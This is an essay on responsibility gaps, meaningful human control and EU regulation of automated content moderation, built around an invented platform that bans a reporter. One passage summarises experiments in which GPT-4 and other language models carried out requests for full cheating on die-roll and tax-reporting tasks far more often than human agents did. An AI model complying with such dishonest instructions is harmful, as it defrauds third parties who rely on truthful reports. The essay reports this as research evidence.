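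Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe three problems that arise when no one is responsible. People who can legitimately avoid blame have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to be compensated, and those who were wronged have no one to be angry at, which may tempt them to look for a scapegoat. The first two problems have possible remedies other than blame, such as fines, audits and a fund for victims, but the third is harder to fix with money.

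Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse through no one's fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would treat AI the same way, as long as using it reduces total risk and keeps each person's risk to a minimum, and the AI fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost.

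This is a good reply to the claim that every harm needs a culprit, but somebody has to decide what counts as a reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller's standard would tend to leave that decision to engineers. They draw a comparison with medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done. On social media, the company itself usually decides how many errors are tolerable. If it had to keep the risk to each person as low as possible, it would also need to know its error rates in small languages as well as large ones, and Meta has not published such figures.

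Danaher even argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Moderation includes choices in which either answer will wrong someone, such as whether to show footage of a massacre when some of the victims' relatives want the world to see it and others want it hidden. It may be a relief if no individual has to bear responsibility for that decision. The reporter's case is different because the right answer was clear and the platform failed to reach it.

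### Whether the company can take the blame

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that when people let a language model decide for them, there may be no professional responsibility or liability for its advice, and no recourse. Their warning concerns private users asking about, for example, health or money. When a platform uses a model to remove a post, a company has chosen to use it on other people, so the company is an obvious candidate to answer for the result, regardless of what any individual employee knew.

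This reply is strong. The company had both the knowledge and the control that were divided between the engineer and the executive. It can change its threshold, hire more reviewers and require its departments to talk to each other. It also profits from automation and can pay for the damage.

Holding the company responsible works best for compensation, since a company can pay without anyone first proving that a particular employee was at fault. Money or a restored post may still be a poor remedy. If the reporter's screenshot is restored after a week, the people who would have read it have moved on. Whether courts would make a company pay is a separate question, and American law has its own rules on it. But a society could accept Matthias's argument and still decide that whoever uses the machine must cover the losses.

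Blame is harder to assign than financial liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci insist that finding out who pays does not settle who is responsible, and they quote a description of companies and bureaucracies as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". A rich company may treat fines as a running cost, and public criticism and political pressure can then affect it more than the fines do. When a company "takes full responsibility", the executive who made the decision may keep her job and her bonus.

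Blaming the company still makes sense if it had the means to know better. People can resent its carelessness, demand reasons and expect it to change its rules, which it has procedures to do. But they should blame individuals as well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the manager of a car company is culpable if she puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less certain about developers, who have less power over such decisions. By the same reasoning, the platform's executive deserves more blame than its engineer, even though the engineer knew more about the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a remedy they call tracing, which means making sure in advance that a suitable person understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

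A small gap remains even then. Suppose the platform tested its model thoroughly in every language, told users how often it was wrong and handled appeals within an hour, but still removed the reporter's post. The company would owe her an explanation and her post back, but nobody would deserve blame, as in Simpson and Müller's bridge example. A platform that had skipped the tests would not have that excuse. Matthias is right that blameless harm is possible, but on social media his argument covers far fewer cases than his conclusion suggests.

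### Does delegation make people less honest?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people take less care when they can avoid blame. This is partly a claim about behaviour, which researchers can test. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. They ran 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

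In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every 1 they reported, two cents for every 2, and so on, up to six cents for every 6. The researchers knew the true rolls, so they could tell who had lied. In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. The last column of the table is a rough comparison with jobs on a platform and was not part of the experiment.

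| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants | Nearest job on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | Reviewer who decides each case |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% | Policy author |
| A machine trained on a set of examples that the participant chose | About 50% | Person who selects training data |
| A machine with a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | Executive who sets a target |

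In a second experiment with 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, while everyone else could choose whether to use the machine. About half of those given the choice used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment.

The 15% needs some caution because the researchers counted people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, so any of the other six settings counted as at least partial cheating. But the main results held when they used the reported rolls as the measure, and the pattern also held when they changed the dial's labels. They hadn't expected the drop to 75%. Even when participants had to write the false rule themselves, more of them cheated than when they had to report each roll.

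In another experiment, researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, the language model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents complied 42% of the time, even though the humans lost a bonus by refusing.

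The researchers then repeated the comparison with a game in which participants declared earnings and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. Humans complied with requests for full cheating 26% of the time, while GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. Three other models also complied more often than people did. A general reminder about honesty had limited effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added after the user's instructions, worked best. All four models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the systems that platforms use in 2026.

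Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that behaviour was more cooperative under delegation. It also describes an earlier experiment with human agents, in which people tended to choose the agents who would give the least to others, so delegating to a person can make people less generous too.

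The experiments don't show that 85% of executives would behave badly, because platform staff are in a very different position from someone who can earn a few cents by lying about a die roll. Staff aren't paid for each wrongful removal, and they work in teams and leave records. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out such social influences. Managers also don't normally want wrongful removals, which are a side effect of trying to save money or act faster.

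The comparison between ways of instructing a machine is more relevant. A manager who would never write "remove threatened people's screenshots" might approve a target of halving human review, even if some of those screenshots would be removed as a result. The experiments make this more plausible but did not test it.

The results on obedience are relevant to a different danger, that a company might deliberately remove lawful posts. If it told its human moderators to delete posts about a strike, some might refuse or call a journalist. If a language model did the moderating, the company might only have to change a sentence in its policy. Human moderators might refuse less often than the people in the experiment did, because they would risk their jobs rather than a small bonus, but even those who obeyed would know what the company had asked them to do.

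## The case for meaningful human control

Tracing, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's proposed remedy for responsibility gaps, comes from a wider theory of how people can control autonomous machines. The theory began with autonomous weapons, which campaigners and many governments agreed must stay under "meaningful human control". But they couldn't tell engineers what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work it out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, both for weapons and for other machines such as self-driving cars.

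Advocates of meaningful human control deny that having a human present is enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she controls very little. She may lack the information to decide otherwise, or the power to change the part of the process that matters most.

### Tracking and tracing

The theory starts from the view of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic may know she ought to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to, so her decisions don't respond to a reason she accepts. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to automated systems, which they treat as part of the process by which people act.

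Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Good results alone therefore don't show that a system is tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did very well, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

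Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Her responsibility can date from long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

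Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human decision shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control a machine from a distance, through planning and rules, although they doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough. A platform could also meet the standard while letting software delete spam that no employee has seen.

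### Where an automatic ban can fail

Suppose the invented platform permanently bans anyone who threatens arson, and its software bans the reporter under this rule for posting a screenshot of a threat against her. She loses ten years of posts and her contact with her sources.

We can check for tracking by changing one fact at a time. If the reporter had written the threat, the policy team would want her account closed. She received it, so they would want her account left alone. The software closes the account in both cases because it responds to words about burning down a house, much as the other program responded to snow. Its statistics may still look excellent if most people who post such words are making threats.

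Tracking can fail in other ways too. If someone hijacks an account and posts a threat from it, the software may detect the threat but miss that the account's owner didn't write it. If the policy team adds an exception to a rule, a classifier trained on earlier decisions may not apply it.

It can also be unclear whose reasons the software should track. The policy team wants to protect people from threats, the executive wants to save money, and the reporter wants her account back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must identify the relevant people and reasons, but leave room for disagreement about which ones those are. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to it but not to more distant ones. On the platform, software might ban every account with a score above 0.95, as instructed, and still defeat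 the policy's purpose of protecting people like the reporter.

Tracing fails if the engineer knows the error rate but thinks the appeals staff are responsible for any mistakes, while the appeals staff accept that responsibility but treat a score of 0.96 as near proof. The platform could fix this by putting one manager in charge of permanent bans, showing her the test results for each rule and language, and making clear that she is responsible for what the software does. She wouldn't have to read each case, but she would need the power to stop the bans if the results were poor.

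Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a company deliberately programmed its software to ban people who organise strikes, and an executive understood and accepted what it would do, both conditions for control could be met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. She is to blame because she controls the weapon. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses a stricter view, on which a system must respond to reasons that actually justify an action, whatever motivates the people in charge. This view would rule out the ban on strike organisers, but somebody would then have to decide which of the company's reasons were good. The original theory is more useful for identifying who should be held responsible, but it needs separate rules about what companies may do.

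### Four properties engineers can check

These conditions are too abstract to build from directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned them into four properties that designers can work towards, and illustrated these with automated cars and hiring software.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues begin with an explicit limit on where an AI system may operate. Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. The researchers would add moral limits, covering what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A social media platform, for example, might let software close day-old spam accounts but forbid it to close the account of anyone reporting on violence. Its managers could also decide that software should never impose permanent bans.

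People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. Their representations don't match if, for example, an appeals reviewer thinks the software's score of 0.96 measures how serious a threat is, when it measures how likely the post is to be a threat.

The next property is that nobody should bear more responsibility than her authority allows, or have more authority than she has the ability to use. A reviewer who may overturn a ban but cannot see the caption lacks the ability to use her authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

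Finally, each of the system's actions should be linked to the human decisions behind it. When a person makes a choice with moral consequences, she should know at the time that she is responsible for it. Afterwards, anyone investigating an outcome should be able to find the choices that led to it. For the reporter's ban, a log would record which version of the policy the model was given, who approved the threshold and what test results they had seen. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may require more than tracing originally did. This property is the easiest of the four for an outsider to check, because she only has to find out whether the log exists. The moral limits are much harder to check, since people disagree about where they lie.

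### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

A company can employ thousands of reviewers and still leave the decisions to software. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this quasi-automation, in which people merely rubber-stamp what a machine has decided. One of his examples is Facebook's outsourced moderation before 2019. An algorithm chose which posts reviewers saw, they had a few seconds for each one, and another algorithm checked their answers. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept the reviewers partly to suggest that humans were making the decisions. Some of his evidence about Facebook is anecdotal, but the working conditions he describes would leave reviewers little room to decide.

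He proposes seven tests, which apply just as well to the person who handles the reporter's appeal. She is more likely to be a rubber stamp if:

- she has very little time for each case;
- she lacks the qualifications to judge it;
- she would bear much of the legal liability for a mistake;
- she gets little psychological or other support;
- she has to adapt to the system, when it should be designed to serve her;
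- she cannot see all the relevant information;
- she lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever does so.

Although people often take more care when they are liable, Wagner includes the test about liability because a company may have put someone in the role mainly to take the blame, like the worker in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The last test needs care, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the software may be right that often. The company could find out which by adding some known mistakes to her queue. If she overturns those and approves the rest, that suggests she is checking the decisions.

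Wagner's tests also show why simply hiring more people may not help. If the company doubled its reviewers but still hid the caption from them, the reporter would be no better off.

### What the human is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. The paper lists nine purposes the person could serve, and the right-hand column applies each one to the reporter's ban.

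| Purpose | What the person would do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Notice that the reporter received the threat and didn't write it |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop all bans, if the software malfunctions |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignity | Make sure the reporter is treated as a person |
| Accountability | Take the liability or criticism if the ban is wrong |
| Standing in | Serve as proof that the company has done something, or represent human values |
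| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that would otherwise go to a machine |
| Interface | Help the reporter use the system |

One reviewer can serve several of these purposes, but may also serve one while failing another. A slow, courteous reviewer may protect the reporter's dignity and still uphold the wrong decision, while a fast one may correct more mistakes without explaining any of them. The third purpose in the table most directly addresses the reporter's question about why she lost her account, though a reviewer could serve it badly by sending her a template reply.

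Correction by reviewers can mean fixing a plain factual error, adjusting a generally sound rule to an unusual case, or counteracting a bias against a group. The reporter needs the second kind, because a rule against posting threats makes sense for most people who post them. Crootof and colleagues also warn that human review can leave many errors in place. In Michigan, a system that accused people of benefit fraud was wrong 93% of the time without human involvement and 44% of the time with a human reviewer.

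Accountability can go wrong too. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. The destroyer's new navigation system had a confusing display, and two helmsmen had not realised which station controlled the steering. No one responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed almost half a billion dollars to build a modified version and install it on its destroyers over the next decade.

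Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, objects more generally that requiring human oversight often makes a government's use of faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. A platform's promise of human review could have the same effect. Stating the purpose of the review would at least make the promise testable, since a company that offers review to correct mistakes can publish how many it corrects.

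### Rights to reasons and review in Europe

European Union law turns some of these purposes into rights. Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove content, and normally also when they demote it or suspend or close an account. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the legal or contractual rule applied and the ways to challenge the decision. However, software may write the statement, so the reporter could receive reasons that no person had considered.

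When a user complains, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of the complaint. "Supervision" could mean that a reviewer reads each complaint, or that experts direct a largely automated process. The legal scholars Griffin and Stallman favour systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff over large numbers of reviewers. That approach fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory fairly well, but it may disappoint a user who expects someone to read what she wrote.

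Article 21 also lets her take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, at little or no cost. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. She can still go to court. The smallest companies are exempt from the duties in Articles 20 and 21.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, goes further in principle. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

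Wagner worried that companies could avoid such rules by adding a human who changes nothing. European data protection authorities had already tried to prevent this by saying that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rules harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

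On a platform, a score of 0.96 might likewise count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. This is an inference, because the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. But it would be strange if a company could avoid the ruling by having its own staff routinely approve its scores.

The Amsterdam District Court applied these rights to social media in two rulings in July 2024. X had secretly restricted the visibility of a Dutch user's account after he posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. In one case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision that affected him significantly, since he used the account for his work, and ordered X to give him information about it. In the other, it found that X had failed to give him the statement of reasons the DSA requires. The rulings matter because a user can hardly contest a restriction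 he doesn't know about. They don't establish that every demoted post affects its author enough for Article 22 to apply.

Article 22 of the GDPR also does not require a person to check every removal. The DSA was written on the assumption that platforms will automate moderation, and it adds safeguards, so there is a good argument that it authorises automated decisions under the GDPR's exception. On that reading, the user's protection comes mainly from the right to reasons and the complaint procedure.

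Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to the tracing condition. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. But moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament tried to add the recommendation systems of large social media platforms, and the final text left them out. The European Commission can extend the list, but for now platforms' moderation falls mainly under the DSA, whose risk assessments and audits concern the whole system.

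### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Users elsewhere depend much more on what companies choose to offer. On Meta's platforms they could ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about a post, but not the loss of an account. On 4 June 2026 the Board published its first decision on a permanent ban, in the case of the Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. Meta had referred the case as a pilot.

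The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes five posts from the account. Two showed a bullseye over the journalist's face, and a third attacked her with a sexual slur. The other two contained an anti-gay slur and a picture of an apparent sex act. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After their first request for a review, Meta removed the post with the sexual slur. It identified the threats and closed the account only after they made a second request.

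The Board agreed with the ban and the removal of all five posts. It found that the threats were credible and that the user had ignored many earlier penalties. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Instagram had no temporary suspension between that penalty and a permanent ban.

The journalist needed a human reviewer at least as much as the account holder did. The Board pointed out that she would have had no recourse without friends at Meta. Faster action could also have given the account holder more chances to change his behaviour. A theory should therefore consider the journalist's reasons as well as the banned user's.

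The decision offered the industry five principles:

1. Users should have clear and complete rules about what leads to a permanent ban.
2. They should get detailed reasons, including the role of automation and of any government request.
3. Companies should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Appeals should be fair and effective, let users explain themselves in writing, and give priority to human review in edge cases.
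5. Companies should publish detailed figures on account bans.

Under the fourth principle, the Board warned that an appeal isn't effective if it sends the same information through the same automated process. It also suggested letting users label an appeal with an exception such as news reporting or satire. This would help the reporter by giving the reviewer, or the software, the fact missing from her caption.

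In many of the more than 750 public comments, people said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material they had never posted. Others said strangers had hijacked their accounts, or Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened new accounts to pay for customer support and then lost those as well. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal, and people who believe Meta treated them fairly had little reason to write. The comments therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Meta is wrong, but they illustrate how a ban looks to someone who cannot find out the reason for it.

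The case was also an odd test of automatic bans, because Meta's own experts had made the decision. The Board could confirm that people reached the right result after two requests from inside the company, but it could not determine what software would have done or how well Meta handles appeals from users without contacts at the company.

The Board made no formal recommendations for Meta to accept or reject, and Engadget thought it unclear whether the company would make substantial changes. The Board continued its reviews, announcing in December that it would examine the closure of an Instagram account with Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

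### Which decisions to keep for people

The obvious objection is that people cannot review everything. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. If the figure were two billion and each case took ten minutes, Meta would need about 185,000 full-time reviewers for bans alone.

Few advocates of human control ask for this. They want people to handle only decisions that are severe, hard to reverse or borderline. Many disabled accounts are presumably fakes or spam that nobody will miss. If one in 200 (an invented figure) of those two billion accounts were an established account belonging to a real person, about 930 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the ten million cases. That would be expensive, but Meta already has thousands of reviewers.

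Choosing which cases people should review is harder than counting them. A platform could send people only the cases in which its software has low confidence, but that would have excluded the reporter's screenshot, which the software flagged with a confidence of 0.96. The severity of the penalty is a better guide, because it doesn't rely on the software to flag its own possible mistakes. The Oversight Board makes a similar point about bans for a single violation, where the user loses far more than one post if the software is wrong.

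Human review doesn't have to delay urgent action either. The platform could hide an apparent threat at once and suspend the account for a few days, then have a reviewer decide whether to ban it permanently. It should keep the user's photos and contacts so that they can be restored if she wins an appeal. On Instagram, Meta would first have to introduce the temporary suspension that the Board found missing. A suspension would protect the journalist in the Board's case, and the reporter would lose access for a few days instead of losing her account.

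The DSA guarantees the involvement of qualified staff only after a complaint, which favours people who know their rights and have time to use them. Automatic human review before a permanent ban would also cover everyone else. It is worth paying for only if reviewers can catch the software's mistakes, which depends on the evidence they have and the working conditions Wagner describes.

Most decisions would still go through without a person seeing them, and somebody would have to choose which ones get human review. If a manager classifies a two-week suspension as minor, millions of users may lose the chance of that review. Under the tracing condition, she should be the person responsible, and she should know before she signs off that she will have to answer for the cases nobody reads.

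## The case for judging the whole system

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, would pay more attention to that manager than to any reviewer. She thinks debates about moderation dwell on individual posts and neglect the choices that determine how a platform treats all of them. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day will get some wrong whatever it does. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she therefore asks which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a platform should prefer.

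Her example is Facebook's ban on adverts for medical face masks, introduced in March 2020 to stop profiteering during the pandemic. A month later, the company's software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while scammers' adverts still got through. Even someone who supported the ban had to decide whether it was worse to block the volunteers or to let the scammers through.

The answer can change with the circumstances. Before some tense events, Facebook has slowed the spread of posts and enforced its rules more strictly, accepting that it would remove more innocent posts. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, a technology policy podcast, that this may be a reasonable trade-off, but outsiders need data to check whether it works.

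On the invented platform, the choices that matter most to Douek are the wording of the exception, the 0.95 threshold, the number of reviewers and how many innocent posts the company will remove to catch a real threat. People made all of these choices before the reporter posted her screenshot. Douek therefore compares moderation to public administration, where an agency must set up procedures for a huge number of cases, and thinks the comparison with a court is misleading.

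Her remedies also apply before anything goes wrong. She wants platforms to publish annual moderation plans and submit to audits. She also wants them to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with other incentives, because reporting on Facebook suggested that its lobbyists and growth teams had interfered with moderators' decisions. Banks separate conflicting jobs in a similar way. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply in the Harvard Law Review, disputes how new this approach is, but regulators could use it even if it isn't new.

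### Why appeals correct too little

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) calls the usual remedy, reviewing each decision after the fact, "accountability theatre". One reason is that appeals come from an unrepresentative group. The Oversight Board once reported 20 times as many appeals from people whose content Facebook had removed as from people who wanted somebody else's removed. Douek sees no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts, so a company that learns from appeals will hear a lot about wrongful removals and little about missed violations.

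Appeals also come late, and Douek doubts that correcting a decision about a Facebook post six months afterwards adds much, because the world has moved on. The person who hears the appeal may not be able to see what went wrong. If fifty accounts harass someone together, each message can look harmless, and if a lobbyist has pressured the moderators, the post won't show it. Douek estimates that Facebook made about 300,000 removal decisions during her interview, and a thorough hearing for each would slow everything down.

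These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone. But individual cases can lead to wider changes. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the Board with some meaningful reforms to Meta's systems. Adding up appeals can also expose a failing system.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) is a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees. It starts from the fact that when a company reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same rule, it admits that the removal was wrong by its own standard. There must therefore be at least as many wrongful removals as such reversals, even if the people who appealed are unrepresentative of everyone affected by removals.

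In one illustration, a platform has said that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Nobody has to check a sample of the other removals to show this. Some of the reversals may have been goodwill gestures or may have relied on new evidence, but the platform still missed its target unless these made up more than 36.2% of the reversals. Only then would the admitted mistakes fall below the 30,000 that the target allows.

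The check can show that a platform is making mistakes, but not that it is accurate. Reversals may be rare because the platform makes few mistakes, because users have given up on appealing, or because reviewers refuse nearly every appeal. A company could even pass the check by granting fewer appeals.

### Whether size is an excuse

Douek accepts the platforms' size as a fact and thinks that moderating them without automated tools would be a disaster. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern their users, is less willing to accept their size. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), he questions the common claim that the size of Facebook or YouTube makes automation inevitable. He argues that even if software could moderate well, that would not mean it should. If a platform is too large for people to moderate, that may be a reason to limit its growth. According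 to an essay in the magazine Logic, the public meanwhile accepts that on platforms this large, even images of child sexual abuse are sometimes available, if only briefly.

Gillespie's doubt offers little guidance to a regulator facing a company that already has billions of users, but it does weaken one of the company's defences. A platform that chose to grow faster than its ability to moderate cannot treat the volume of posts as bad luck. It should have to show that its errors are tolerable for a company with its resources.

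### What European law requires

The DSA combines the individual rights that Douek distrusts with several duties that concern the whole system. They build on one another:

1. **Reporting on automated tools (Article 15).** Platforms must publish regular reports that explain what their automated moderation is for, how accurate it is, how often it may be wrong and what safeguards apply. The official template asks for accuracy, precision and recall, and for the method behind each figure. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official language.
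2. **A public database of reasons (Article 24(5)).** Whenever a platform restricts a post or account and owes the user a statement of reasons, it must also send that statement, without personal data, to a database that the European Commission runs. It must do so without undue delay.
3. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks that its design and use create. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and users' well-being. The assessment must consider how the platform's moderation and recommendation systems affect those risks.
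4. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, for example by changing its recommendation algorithm or its moderation process.
5. **Independent audit (Article 37).** Every year an outside auditor checks whether a very large platform has met these duties. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, it makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

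If the invented platform were large enough, Article 34 would require it to assess whether its policy on threats silences the people who receive them, even if nobody had appealed. An auditor could then examine whether the platform had looked seriously for the problem, although the platform would choose and pay the auditor.

Agarwal and colleagues detail a gap in the first duty. The law never defines "accuracy", so one company can have experts re-examine a random sample of removals while another counts every removal that wasn't successfully appealed as correct. The second company's figure improves when it rejects more appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to announce a target in advance, so a company can publish a bad result without breaking any promise, and the check on reversals has nothing to test.

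### What the database reveals

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted for the second half of 2025. The statements don't show what share of moderation decisions software makes, because the companies fill in the form so differently that a combined percentage would mostly measure how they understand the question. TikTok labelled most of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled almost none that way, even though it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but marked none of their decisions in these statements as fully automated, a mismatch that *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* had already pointed out in 2025.

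The number of decisions is also uncertain. The table compares the database with the platforms' reports for one type of action, in which a platform enforces its own terms on its own initiative. In principle, the two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
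| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Facebook's figures are close, while YouTube's differ by a factor of more than 170. YouTube may have filed the same actions under another heading, so the gap doesn't prove that it hid anything, but an outsider cannot tell which number to use. Some entries also arrive late. The median delay was almost zero at LinkedIn, 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, which sent nothing on 52 days of the half-year.

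The reports on accuracy were also uneven. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave figures by language, and only the two Meta platforms covered all 24 official EU languages, including small ones such as Maltese. Platforms don't have to report accuracy for languages that are not official in the EU, and these figures predate Meta's large shift to language models in 2026.

A single entry gives little information about why a platform removed a post. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that more than 99.8% of entries rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of their terms. The platform could accurately file the reporter's screenshot under either violence or the catch-all, because a post that breaks the rule on violence also breaks the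 terms. Ranucci and colleagues think this design may partly explain the vague entries, which others have blamed on companies doing the minimum. They suggest adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule the platform enforced.

Better categories would not show whether a decision was right, because the database deliberately leaves out the post itself. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, the database is meant to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. Researchers can use it to find companies whose figures contradict each other, but they would need access to the posts to find wrongful removals.

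In their risk reports, the platforms described measures to protect the 2024 European Parliament elections, and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had taken the most. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions recorded in the database over the eight months around the elections and found no meaningful change in the pattern. The platforms may have changed little, or they may have changed things that the form doesn't record, such as how widely the feed spread a post. Tessa and colleagues could not tell which, so they could not confirm from the database that the promised measures had any effect.

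### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission, which supervises very large platforms, can demand evidence that the database lacks. In February 2026 it announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommendation system. In its view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm the well-being of users, including children, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends videos. TikTok rejected the findings.

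Preliminary findings are a formal accusation and leave the outcome open. TikTok has the right to inspect the evidence and respond, and it can offer changes. Only a final decision against the company can lead to a fine for the breach, which can be up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The case of a teenager who scrolls until three in the morning supports Douek's view more strongly than any case about a removed post. She has no decision to appeal, because nobody has removed her content or closed her account. Each video she watches may be harmless. A regulator can find the problem, if there is one, only by looking at the platform's design and at how large numbers of people use it.

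### Wrongs that an average hides

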